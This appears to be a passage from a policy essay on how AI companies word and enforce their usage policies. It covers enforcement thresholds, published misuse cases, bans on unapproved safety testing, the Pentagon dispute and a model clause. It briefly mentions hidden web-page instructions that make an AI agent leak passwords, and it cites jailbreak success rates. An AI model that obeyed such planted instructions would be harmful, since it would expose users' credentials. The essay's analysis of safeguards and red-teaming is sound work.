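Detailed prohibitions also leave the provider free to decide how sure it must be before it acts. The version of Anthropic's usage policy effective 6 June 2024 had two items on breaking into computer systems, in a section on privacy, and mentioned malware in a section on fraud. The current version has eight items on attacks against computers and networks. But Anthropic also gave itself more freedom to enforce its prohibitions. Under the older version, it could restrict access if it "learn[ed]" that a user had violated the policy. It now needs only to "suspect" that a user "may have" done so. Users can now see more clearly what to avoid but have less protection if the company is mistaken.

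### When a rule is worth writing

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the best-known economic account of the choice between rules and standards. Lawmakers who ban driving above 55 miles an hour have to work out a suitable speed in advance. If they ban driving at an "excessive" speed, drivers have to estimate what that means, and a court decides afterwards.

A rule usually costs more to write, and a standard costs more each time someone has to interpret it. How often the conduct occurs is therefore important, because the cost of working out a rule arises once but the savings recur with every case. The number of cases at which a rule starts to pay is:

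break-even number = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case

Suppose it costs $60,000 more to research, write and test a definition of fake reviews than to ban "deceptive" use, and that judging an account takes $12 of a reviewer's time under the general ban but $2 under the definition. The definition then saves $10 per account and pays for itself after 6,000 accounts. A provider that sees 300,000 such accounts a year would recover the cost in about a week, while one that sees five a year would need 1,200 years.

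The cases also need to be alike. Even if a provider sees thousands of deceptive accounts, a single definition won't settle both a romance scam and invented quotations for a newspaper. The provider would do better to write a rule for each common type of deception and keep the general ban for the rest.

Kaplow also counts the cost to people who want to obey the law. If 2,000 marketing firms each spent $200 finding out what "deceptive" covered, they would spend $400,000 in total, far more than the provider would spend defining the term. Because the provider doesn't pay the firms' costs, it will write fewer rules than would be worthwhile for everyone together if it considers only its own.

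Kaplow treats how detailed a rule is as a separate question from when its content is decided, though critics often assume that rules must be crude. A limit of 1,000 messages a day is a simple rule, but a provider could write a complex one that counted messages across accounts and exempted newsletters people signed up for. Such a rule might be as accurate as a careful reviewer applying the word "spam", and users could read it beforehand.

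Users would still have to find and understand a clearer rule. Kaplow (2012) includes the spread of information in his analysis in *General Characteristics of Rules*, and a rule doesn't help users if none of them reads it. Felix's argument for memorable principles therefore has some force, but only against publishing a long list by itself. A provider can put the principle at the top and the details below it for anyone who needs them.

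Kaplow's argument supports open wording most strongly for new kinds of misuse. The first time someone hides instructions in a web page to make an AI agent leak passwords, nobody knows how often it will happen again or which variations matter, so writing a detailed rule would mean guessing. After reviewers have decided twenty similar cases the same way, the provider has already done most of the work of writing a rule. If it still publishes only the word "harmful", it saves little effort and leaves users to guess what its reviewers have already settled.

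### Experiments on rules and compliance

Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, asked people to edit a document. Some participants got specific instructions and others got vague ones. The researchers also varied whether the instructions referred to good faith and whether they included monitoring, which made eight combinations.

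The researchers expected that combining specific instructions with monitoring would increase compliance but harm performance and trust. They expected better results from combining specific instructions with an appeal to good faith. For tasks such as editing, where people need information and guidance, they found that specific instructions led to better performance than a vague standard.

An AI user who wants to follow the rules is in a similar position to those editors. A recruiter who has to "meaningfully review" a model's ranking of job applicants, for example, would probably do it better with a description of what a review involves. The experiment is less relevant to criminals, who aren't trying to do the task well.

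Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, found a more limited effect. Rules and standards affected compliance differently only when participants had information about social norms. People who use chatbots can rarely see what others do with them, so they may resemble the participants without that information. More precise rules alone might then do little to improve compliance, although they could still help users who are unsure what is allowed.

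Neither experiment involved AI accounts or the threat of losing one. Their results are a modest reason to expect that clearer rules would improve cooperative users' behavior, but they provide no evidence that clearer rules would encourage determined attackers.

### Whether safety classifiers need specific policies

A safety classifier also needs a description of what it should catch. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) listed permitted and restricted content in ordinary language and had a model generate training examples from the list. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

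The figures show that a classifier built from a written policy can stop most attacks without refusing many more harmless requests. But they compare a protected model with an unprotected one, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from specific wording. A fairer test would be to train two classifiers in the same way, one on a detailed policy and one on a ban on "harmful" content, then compare their mistakes. The classifiers in this study also blocked individual answers, while closing an account requires more evidence about its user.

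Anthropic has also used detailed categories to study accounts it had banned, comparing 832 of them with MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' techniques. It reports that malicious users were relying on AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It says it then updated Claude's classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its other detection tools to behaviour it had identified in the analysis. Its account doesn't measure how much accuracy improved. Attackers can read the same database, yet Anthropic found it useful for detection, so publishing a detailed description of misuse doesn't necessarily make the misuse harder to find.

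### Whether reported misuse needed a general ground

The misuse cases that AI companies publish can be used to test the argument that new harms appear faster than companies can write rules against them. Flexible grounds contribute more to safety enforcement if a company often needed general wording to ban dangerous users, and less if its specific prohibitions already covered most cases.

Ten cases from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea. Three come from an Anthropic threat report (2025), published while the company's June 2024 policy was in force, and two from its September 2026 report. Four are in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February. The last is in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), which describes accounts, probably from China, that produced comments and cartoons criticising American technology policy.

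| Report | Cases | Closest wording in the policy | Type of prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | A store for stolen payment cards, a romance scam bot and a service selling synthetic identities | "scams", "fraudulent activities", "illicitly acquired goods" | Specific |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Russian espionage and data theft linked to ShinyHunters | The section on attacks against computers and networks | Specific |
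| OpenAI, February 2026 | Four covert influence operations | "deceit", "impersonation" | General |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign | "deceit", "impersonation" | General |

Specific prohibitions cover five of the ten cases, and general ones cover the other five. The split depends on how one classifies OpenAI's short items. OpenAI doesn't name covert influence operations in its usage policies, and its changelog lists no change to the items on deception since October 2025. But "impersonation" is more definite than "harmful", and counting it as specific might put all ten cases in that group. Either way, none of the ten needed a catch-all, such as a ban on use that "could cause risk or harm".

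OpenAI could also have written a specific ban on covert influence operations in advance. In June 2024 Anthropic already prohibited creating fake personas to "falsely attribute content or mislead others about its origin". A ban like this can cover new tactics because it describes the deception and leaves the method open. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. OpenAI thought the tactic was probably new, but it still relied on fake personas.

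A second test compares the seven types of harm in Anthropic's September 2026 report with its June 2024 policy, which it wrote about 18 months before the earliest of those cases. That policy already named or clearly described six of them:

- attacks on computer systems;
- deceptive influence campaigns;
- surveillance of people without their consent;
- scams and fraud;
- the design of weapons;
- the use of Claude's outputs to train other models.

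The old policy's specific rules may not have covered all biological misuse. They banned "dangerous materials" and systems designed to harm people but didn't mention biology. They would have covered someone making a biological weapon, but perhaps not a scientist whose experiments could accidentally make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's current policy prohibits modifying biological agents to change how deadly or transmissible they are. Before that rule was added, a general ground for cutting off access might have been useful, since the potential harm is severe enough that even a short gap matters.

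The companies' own descriptions suggest that most misuse is less novel than advocates of flexible rules assume. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes Anthropic's 2026 cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Even if AI makes fraud much faster, it may not make fraud harder to describe in a rule.

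Ten cases are a small and uneven sample. Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale* counts ten case studies in Anthropic's August 2025 report alone, all leading Anthropic to cut off access. Virtualization Review's *Malware, Scams, Influence Ops* (2025) counts ten more in OpenAI's June 2025 report. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are its most notable and novel, which should favour the argument for flexibility. But a company may prefer not to publicise a ban based only on a vague suspicion of "risk", so such bans could be common without appearing in these reports.

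A matching prohibition also doesn't prove that the company relied on it. The company may have acted under a broader clause, or the conduct may have started under an older policy. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's cyber analysis can't resolve this uncertainty, because Anthropic selected them from bans under the cyber parts of its policy, so a specific prohibition was bound to cover all of them.

A better test would give reviewers a copy of the policy without its catch-all clauses and ask them which clause each account in a random sample of closed accounts had broken. The share of accounts that fitted no remaining clause would show how often closures depend on the catch-all clauses. A provider could run this test without publishing any conversations.

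### Researchers who test models without permission

OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" affects people who want to make its models safer. A university researcher might send a chatbot hundreds of requests for dangerous medical advice to see how often it complies. Her account could look much like that of someone who wanted the advice.

OpenAI encourages similar work in its *Safety best practices*, which recommends that developers "red-team" their own applications. OpenAI's usage policies also allow model evaluation and benchmarking, within the limits on training competing models. A developer who follows this advice and tests her own medical app can reasonably argue that OpenAI asked for the test. The university researcher has no such recommendation to cite, even if she sends the same prompts to the same model. She may wonder whether her work is permitted evaluation or prohibited safety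 testing.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) points out that breaking a usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so a company can respond by closing a researcher's account or taking legal action. The paper proposes that AI companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow established rules for disclosing faults: not to sue them and not to close their accounts. To decide who qualifies, a company could let independent institutions vet researchers or offer them a transparent appeal.

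Klyman, who worked on that proposal, also warned in his survey of usage policies that strict enforcement can keep researchers out and limit beneficial uses. Keeping researchers out harms safety as well as the researchers, because a company that chooses its own testers may never hear from whoever would have found the worst fault.

Providers have good reason to be careful, because attackers can call themselves researchers and some may also do legitimate security work. One of the criminals in Anthropic's ShinyHunters case claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. A blanket exemption for anyone who claims to be doing research would be easy to abuse. Longpre and colleagues' proposal partly answers this objection, since it depends on the researcher's conduct and some outside check.

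More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Later that year, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into flaws in AI models, partly because many of the obstacles to it came from companies' terms and account controls. An exemption wouldn't have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts, so researchers still depended on the companies' own promises.

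Those promises remain limited. Anthropic's June 2024 policy banned jailbreaking without the company's approval, and its current policy still requires prior authorisation, so a university researcher who wants to test Claude itself needs permission. The policy has become clearer about other security work, which it permits if the work is lawful and the user owns the system or has the owner's permission to test it. Someone who takes apart the software in their own television can therefore find an answer in Anthropic's policy to the question OpenAI's users were asking in October 2026.

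OpenAI could make its ban clearer by defining "safety testing" and explaining how to apply for approval. That would help users who don't know whether a few odd prompts count as testing. But it wouldn't satisfy researchers who think they shouldn't need the company's approval, because a clear ban on all unapproved testing would still prohibit their work.

### The Pentagon's objection to gray areas

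In early 2026 the US military complained that Anthropic's restrictions were unclear, but it was also asking the company to remove them. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, and Claude was the first AI model on the military's classified networks. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 15 February 2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic and three other companies to let the military use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

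An unnamed senior administration official told Axios that both categories had considerable gray area, and that it was unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses or have Claude unexpectedly block them. A day later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) attributed a similar complaint to the Pentagon and reported that Anthropic was prepared to loosen its terms, except for those two limits.

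The complaint had some merit. "Mass" surveillance has no obvious minimum, so an analyst couldn't easily tell whether it covers tracking the phones of 5,000 people who live near a military base. People could also disagree about whether a weapon is "fully" autonomous if it chooses its own target after an officer has approved the area. A military planner needs answers to such questions before an operation. Business customers have the same problem with the word "harmful", but an unexpected refusal in a military operation could get people killed.

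Narrowing a prohibition had created some of these gray areas. Anthropic's general usage policy bans weapons design, and that ban is comparatively easy to apply because it covers almost all weapons work. A company that permits some military uses and forbids others has to draw a line between them. The Pentagon therefore had more freedom than ordinary customers but also more borderline cases to resolve.

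Vagueness doesn't seem to have been the main issue, though. The two sides could have tried to agree on definitions, or on someone to answer questions quickly, but the Pentagon publicly demanded that Anthropic give up the limits. Salcedo (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*, quotes the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying on 26 February that the department "will not let any company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". That objection would apply even to a perfectly precise ban, since a company would still have set it.

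The phrase "all lawful purposes" also has gray areas. Lawyers disagree about what surveillance the law allows, especially when an agency buys data instead of collecting it. The main effect of the phrase would be to let the government's lawyers settle such questions, with no separate say for Anthropic.

TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* reports that the disagreement ended the partnership and that the Pentagon turned to more accommodating providers such as OpenAI. Yet OpenAI's usage policies effective 20 November 2026 cover the same two subjects. They require national security customers to preserve human judgement over decisions such as the use of force, and to follow OpenAI's prohibitions on mass domestic surveillance. An officer could still have to ask how much human judgement is enough, or how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass".

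## Drafting grounds that are clear and can reach new harms

A provider can write definite rules for the misuse it already knows about and keep a separate, limited power to act on harms those rules miss. This covers more than a fixed list of prohibitions without giving the provider unlimited power to act on "harm". Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their policies several times since 2023, and comparing the dated versions gives some idea of the advantages and drawbacks of each drafting choice.

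### Defining the term

In October 2025 OpenAI banned automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review in thirteen areas, but didn't explain what made a decision high-stakes. The November 2026 version covers actions, transactions, submissions and other steps that "materially affect" a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. Suppose a landlord's AI agent files eviction papers with a court. Under the old wording, the landlord could argue that filing papers isn't a decision, but the new wording rules out that argument by covering submissions.

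The definition also widened the ban. OpenAI introduced the list of areas with "such as" and added "other consequential interests" at the end. That last phrase brings back some of the vagueness.

A definition can also cover too much. In June 2024 Anthropic banned users from impersonating a human by "presenting results as human-generated". Read literally, this covered a best man who had Claude write his wedding speech and delivered it as his own. Anthropic has since dropped those words and now bans users from convincing people that they are interacting with a human when they are not. Drafters can catch such mistakes by testing a definition against a few dozen ordinary uses before publishing it.

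### Adding examples and exclusions

The main drawback of examples is that they can go out of date. OpenAI's changelog records that in February 2021 the company "clarified the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". That rule was clear, but writing social media posts is now an ordinary use of ChatGPT.

Keeping the examples on a separate page makes them easier to update. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives several examples for AI agents, such as using someone's stored credentials to change their account without authorisation. When Anthropic published the page in 2025, it said the guidance doesn't replace the policy. Users may miss examples that are outside the policy, and may not be able to hold the company to them. A provider could put a few lasting examples in the policy and link to a dated page with the rest.

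Exclusions protect lawful work from a broad ban. In June 2024 Anthropic prohibited violating the security of "any" network or computer, which, read literally, covered people testing their own routers. In September 2025 it added a separate cyber section, headed "Do Not Compromise Computer or Network Systems" according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. The November 2026 version adds "Without Authorization" to that heading and excludes lawful, authorised security work from the ban, including bug bounty programmes that pay people for reporting flaws.

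The position of an exclusion matters as much as its wording. Anthropic's exclusion begins with "This section", so it applies only to the cyber section, but the fraud section also bans phishing and malware. A company that tests its staff with fake phishing emails can't rely on the exclusion under the fraud section. Such a company arguably had a better defence in 2024, when the ban on phishing and malware mentioned content that "can result in direct financial or psychological harm". Anthropic could fix this by starting the exclusion with "Nothing in this policy prohibits".

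A wider exclusion would also make it easier for attackers to claim that it covers them. The provider can reduce that risk by asking for written permission that names the systems and the dates of the test.

### Requiring intent or likely harm

A rule that requires intent to harm doesn't cover careless users, such as the person who wrote the unchecked patient leaflet. Requiring likely harm instead would miss a would-be poisoner who has picked a harmless plant. A general ban works better if either intent or likely harm is enough to break it: "You may not use the service to cause serious harm to others, or in a way that is likely to cause it."

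"Likely" is a much stricter standard than "could", but reviewers will still disagree about what is likely, and the condition misses small harms that add up. One fake review rarely does serious damage, but 50,000 can ruin the reviews on a whole site. Bans on conduct such as fake reviews, spam and the sexual exploitation of children should therefore apply without proof of likely harm.

### Matching the evidence and the measure to the stakes

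How sure a provider should be before it acts depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a user broke the rule, H the harm a measure would prevent if the user did, and C the cost to the user if they didn't. The measure is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives this threshold:

p = C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose a provider suspects a freelance accountant of running a phishing scheme. Suspending her account for a week would cost her $300 if she is innocent and prevent $2,700 of fraud if she is guilty, so suspension is justified if the chance that she is guilty is above 10% (300 ÷ 3,000). Closing the account afterwards would cost her another $6,000 if she is innocent and prevent another $4,000 of fraud if she is guilty, so closure is justified only if that chance is above 60%. If the provider thinks there is a 30% chance that she is guilty, it should suspend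 her account and investigate, but not close it.

The formula gives bad results for extreme harms. If someone might be planning to poison a city's water, H is so large that almost any suspicion would justify closing an account, even that of a student who asks how water treatment works. A drafter can prevent this by requiring specific evidence about the individual user. Another problem is that the provider applies the formula itself and loses little when it wrongly cuts someone off, so it may set C too low.

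Anthropic's September 2023 policy let it warn users, adjust their safety settings or suspend their access if it "discover[ed]" a violation. The June 2024 version left out the warnings and adjusted settings. According to ConductAtlas, warnings returned in November 2026, in a version that lets Anthropic act on suspicion alone. But that version doesn't limit Anthropic to milder measures when it only suspects a violation. Anthropic could allow a warning or a short suspension on reasonable suspicion, and closure only after a person has reviewed the evidence and found a violation.

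Even mild measures do damage if a provider uses them too freely. Claude Fable 5 switches some users to a less capable model when they ask about biology. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had reduced these switches by about 85% in testing. The company expected far fewer on everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results.

Providers can also reduce mistakes by changing what they permit. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. It attributes this partly to letting people use the model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop programs that exploit them.

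### Limiting the catch-all to listed kinds of harm

A catch-all is much easier to understand if it is tied to one kind of harm. OpenAI's November 2026 list on child sexual exploitation ends with "other usage or behaviour that supports the sexual abuse or exploitation of children". That wording can cover a grooming method nobody has thought of yet, and it doesn't threaten people who use ChatGPT for something else.

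OpenAI didn't limit its general right to withhold access in the same way. It added a great deal of detail to its rules, but the sentence that reserves this right is identical in the October 2025 version.

A narrower general clause could cover death, injury, sexual exploitation, serious damage to property or computer systems, and large financial losses caused by deception. It would leave out reputational harm, so a provider couldn't use it against a journalist who reports accurately on a company's debts.

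Any such list of harms will miss something. Suppose a man copies the voice of his neighbour's dead wife and uses it to phone the neighbour every night. He takes no money and causes no injury. Adding "serious distress" to the list would cover him, but it could also cover a woman who uses a model to help write a letter telling her husband she is leaving. If the drafter leaves out distress, the provider may have to write a separate rule for the phone calls, which would come too late to protect the first victim.

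### Letting an emergency suspension lapse

A limited catch-all still lets a provider punish people for conduct it never prohibited. A drafter can reduce this unfairness by allowing only a temporary suspension for an unlisted harm:

1. The provider identifies the conduct and the kind of harm, and suspends the account for up to 14 days.
2. Within that time, it publishes a rule against the conduct or restores access.
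3. If it publishes a rule, it restores access once the user agrees to follow it. It can close the account only if the user then breaks the rule.

Some emergency laws work similarly, expiring unless the legislature renews them. The deadline means a provider can't keep deciding similar cases under the word "harmful" without ever telling users what it has decided. The user also doesn't permanently lose an account over a rule that didn't exist at the time.

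Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy includes this device. OpenAI's apparent seven-day limit on some cyber restrictions is the closest equivalent, but OpenAI doesn't have to publish a rule when the seven days end.

The companies' usual notice period for policy changes is longer than a 14-day suspension. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced changes 27 days before they took effect. Anthropic gave 31 days' notice in 2025, and OpenAI gave 30 in 2026. A provider would therefore need the power to publish an interim rule that applies immediately to new conduct. Other users would have had no advance notice of the rule, so the provider could respond to their first violation with a warning unless the danger was serious.

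Someone might also learn of an abuse they had never thought of by reading the published rule against it. The provider can describe the prohibited result and leave out the technique, but this won't always be enough.

The most serious drawback is that a dangerous user may regain access by promising to behave. For threats to life, the provider could extend the suspension for further fixed periods if a new reviewer finds that the danger remains, much as the Oversight Board recommended after Trump's suspension. Repeated extensions could become the indefinite suspension the Board objected to, so the provider should publish how often it uses them.

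A provider could also get around the device by publishing a new rule as vague as the original ban. The clause should therefore require the new rule to describe the conduct it prohibits, so that "Do not misuse booking systems" wouldn't be enough.

None of the ten published misuse cases compared earlier required a catch-all. If published cases are typical, a provider would seldom need this power, and the device would take little work to run. If many unpublished cases do depend on catch-all grounds, writing rules for them would take more work, but the provider arguably should have done that work already.

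### Promising reasons and a new reviewer

For ordinary cutoffs, a drafter can follow the Santa Clara Principles on what the notice must contain and on requiring a new reviewer. If no rule exists yet, the notice should describe the conduct and the kind of harm instead of citing a rule.

The deadline for deciding an appeal has to be shorter than the suspension, since a three-week review is useless to someone suspended for 14 days. Anthropic doesn't set a deadline for appeals in its usage policy, but it sets targets for applications to its programme for security professionals, and the shortest is two days. Appeals may be harder to decide than applications, and there are very many of them. A provider that can't answer them all quickly could start with paying customers who have lost access to their work, though a free user may be just as innocent.

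### Where more detail widened the bans

Longer rules have not consistently given users more freedom. Some changes since 2024 removed ordinary activities from a ban, while others extended a ban to new people or new conduct.

| Subject | Earlier wording | November 2026 wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: violence | June 2024: "depict graphic violence" | "glorify graphic violence" | Narrower: a war novel can show a battle |
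| Anthropic: weapons sales | June 2024: "market, or distribute weapons" | "Illegally acquire, sell, or transfer weapons" | Narrower: a licensed gun shop can write an advertisement |
| Anthropic: bypassing safeguards | June 2024: only to obtain "harmful outputs" | Any intentional bypass without authorisation | Wider: includes a jailbreak used to get a rude limerick |
| OpenAI: licensed advice | October 2025: "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" | "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice | Narrower: someone asking about their own rash is clearly outside it |
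| OpenAI: uses that need approval | October 2025: "national security or intelligence purposes" | Adds law enforcement | Wider: a police force now needs approval |

Anthropic's ban on weapons has become broader in some respects and narrower in others. In June 2024 it was a single item. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, the September 2025 version had four parts and no longer mentioned marketing or distribution. The current version has six items, one of which covers software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", so a programmer who writes only targeting software can no longer argue that the ban doesn't apply because somebody else makes the weapon.

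OpenAI's contracts must have restricted training other models before its usage policies did. The October 2025 version of the policies has no such ban, but OpenAI describes the new section as a clarification of "existing restrictions", and the section preserves exceptions in the company's Services Agreement.

The new section covers much of the work that comes before training, including writing tasks, filtering data and building the simulated environments in which a model practises. Under it, acceptable work can also become a violation later. For example, a company may use an OpenAI model to score the answers of two other models for benchmarking, but if its engineers later use those scores as rewards to train a rival to ChatGPT, they break the rule.

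OpenAI's rule is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect. It applies to models intended as "alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's models or services, so a hobbyist can train a spam filter on ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic's ban has covered training any AI model since at least September 2023, though users can now ask for authorisation. OpenAI's wording still leaves some cases unclear. For example, a small firm might train a model on ChatGPT's answers so it can cancel its subscription. The firm isn't competing with OpenAI for customers, but its model is a substitute for ChatGPT.

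### Verification programmes and approved exceptions

Instead of defining every acceptable use, a provider can check who the user is. Anthropic's programme for security professionals loosens the automatic safeguards that would otherwise block some of their work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, describes three tiers, which replaced a single level of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals with a paid plan can apply.
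- Red Team Access covers authorised attacks and exploit development. It is for organisations only, with up to 75 users.
- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It is also for organisations only, with up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews applications together with the US government.

Applicants can check before applying whether they have the evidence Anthropic asks for. An individual needs a government photo ID. A testing firm seeking Red Team Access can show, for example, recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense Access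 and two weeks for Red Team Access, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

The programme is narrower than the exclusion in the usage policy. The exclusion allows a hobbyist to try to take control of her own television, but if the safeguards block Claude from helping her develop an exploit, she can't get Red Team Access as an individual.

The two documents also seem to conflict over denial-of-service attacks. A bank might hire a firm to flood its website with traffic to test whether it stays online. The usage policy appears to permit this, because it makes an exception for testing with the owner's permission. But Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks in every tier of the programme and doesn't mention permission. The firm would need to ask Anthropic which document applies.

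Approval for the programme doesn't protect a member from a cutoff, since the usage policy "still applies in full". Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion if we see activity that violates our policies". The condition limits that discretion somewhat, because a member who loses access can argue that no violation occurred.

Exceptions for governments remain much more open-ended. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), dated 16 March, lists what the company considers before it relaxes a restriction, including the agency's legal powers, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse and the degree of democratic oversight. Anthropic sets no minimum for any of these factors, so an agency can't work out in advance whether it qualifies. The company may allow foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but its bans on weapons design, domestic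 surveillance and malicious cyber operations remain.

Government agencies can negotiate their contracts, so they need predictable rules less than hobbyists do. The public has more reason to complain than the agencies do, because people can't tell which restrictions an agency has to follow. Anthropic could publish the restrictions it has relaxed without naming the customers.

A version number for every change would also make clear which text someone is quoting. Two archived copies of Anthropic's policy have the same effective date, 6 June 2024, but only one contains the paragraph on government exceptions, so the date alone doesn't identify the text.

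OpenAI once relied on approval much more broadly. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for OpenAI to review their apps, and until that November they had to register them, according to the changelog in its usage policies. OpenAI then moved to monitoring for violations. It now requires approval again for law enforcement uses and for platforms that give others direct access to its models. Its exceptions for partners apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so a competitor can't rely on them. Case-by-case approval is far more practical for a few hundred organisations than for every developer.

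### A worked redraft

The following clause is invented, but it combines wording that real providers use:

> We may close your account at any time if, at our sole discretion, we consider your use harmful.

Four hypothetical cases can test the clause. An attacker asks for ransomware to lock a hospital's patient records. A security tester writes a similar program with the hospital's written permission and runs it on copies of the files. A novelist writes a murderer's monologue about poisoning his brother, without a recipe that would work. A fourth user has AI agents book every free appointment at a town's clinics and cancel at the last minute so that sick people can't see a doctor, a harm nobody at the provider had foreseen. Under the original clause, the provider could close all four accounts.

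A definition that includes intent and likely harm, without the "sole discretion", already helps:

> We may close your account if we reasonably conclude that your use is intended or likely to cause death, injury, or serious damage to property or computer systems.

This protects the novelist and still covers the attacker. It also covers the clinic bookings if the reviewer thinks missed treatment is likely to injure someone. The tester remains at risk, because a reviewer who sees only the code could reasonably conclude it is meant for an attack.

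Suppose the provider replaces the definition with specific rules and exclusions:

> You may not create or use software to damage, lock or enter a computer system without its owner's permission. You may not seek instructions for injuring a person. These rules do not prohibit testing that the owner has permitted in writing, or fiction without usable instructions. We may close your account if we reasonably conclude that you have broken a rule.

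The tester now has a clear defence, but the provider has no ground to stop the clinic bookings. It next adds a sentence on evidence and measures:

> If we reasonably suspect that you have broken a rule, we may suspend your account for up to seven days. We will close it only if a person reviews the evidence and finds that you probably broke the rule.

The last addition deals with new harms, reasons and appeals:

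> If your use breaks no rule but is likely to cause death, injury, or serious damage to property or computer systems, we may suspend your account for up to 14 days. We will then restore it unless we have published a rule that describes and prohibits that use. If we have, we will restore it once you agree to follow the rule. Whenever we suspend or close your account, we will tell you what you did, when you did it, and which rule or kind of harm is involved. If you appeal, a different person will decide your appeal within three days.

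| Version | Hospital attack | Authorised test | Dark fiction | Clinic bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Closure | Closure possible | Closure possible | Closure |
| Definition | Closure | Closure possible | No cutoff | Closure if the reviewer expects injuries |
| Specific rules | Closure | No cutoff once the tester shows permission | No cutoff | No cutoff |
| With evidence and measures | Suspension, then closure | Suspension possible for up to seven days | Suspension possible for up to seven days | No cutoff |
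| With the emergency clause | Suspension, then closure with reasons | Short suspension possible, with an appeal in three days | Short suspension possible, with an appeal in three days | Suspension for up to 14 days; closure only for breaking a new rule |

The final version is worse than the original at stopping the clinic bookings. Under the original clause, the provider could have closed that account at once. Now the user may return within two weeks and lose the account only if he does it again. The attacker also gets reasons and an appeal, which take up the provider's time, though the suspension stops him from using the account in the meantime.

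The novelist and the tester also lose some protection, because the provider can now suspend them on reasonable suspicion, whereas specific rules alone required a reasonable conclusion. If the hospital has allowed the test for only one weekend, even a three-day appeal would end too late to help the tester. The tester can avoid this by registering the permission beforehand, if the provider has a way to do so. Because an attacker may forge a permission letter, the provider would have to check with the hospital directly.

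The final version is also about ten times as long as the original, and most users won't read it. A provider that sees only a few suspicious accounts a year might reasonably include only the definition and the exclusion for authorised testing, and give its reasons in each case. For a company that bans millions of accounts in six months, the extra length is a small drawback.
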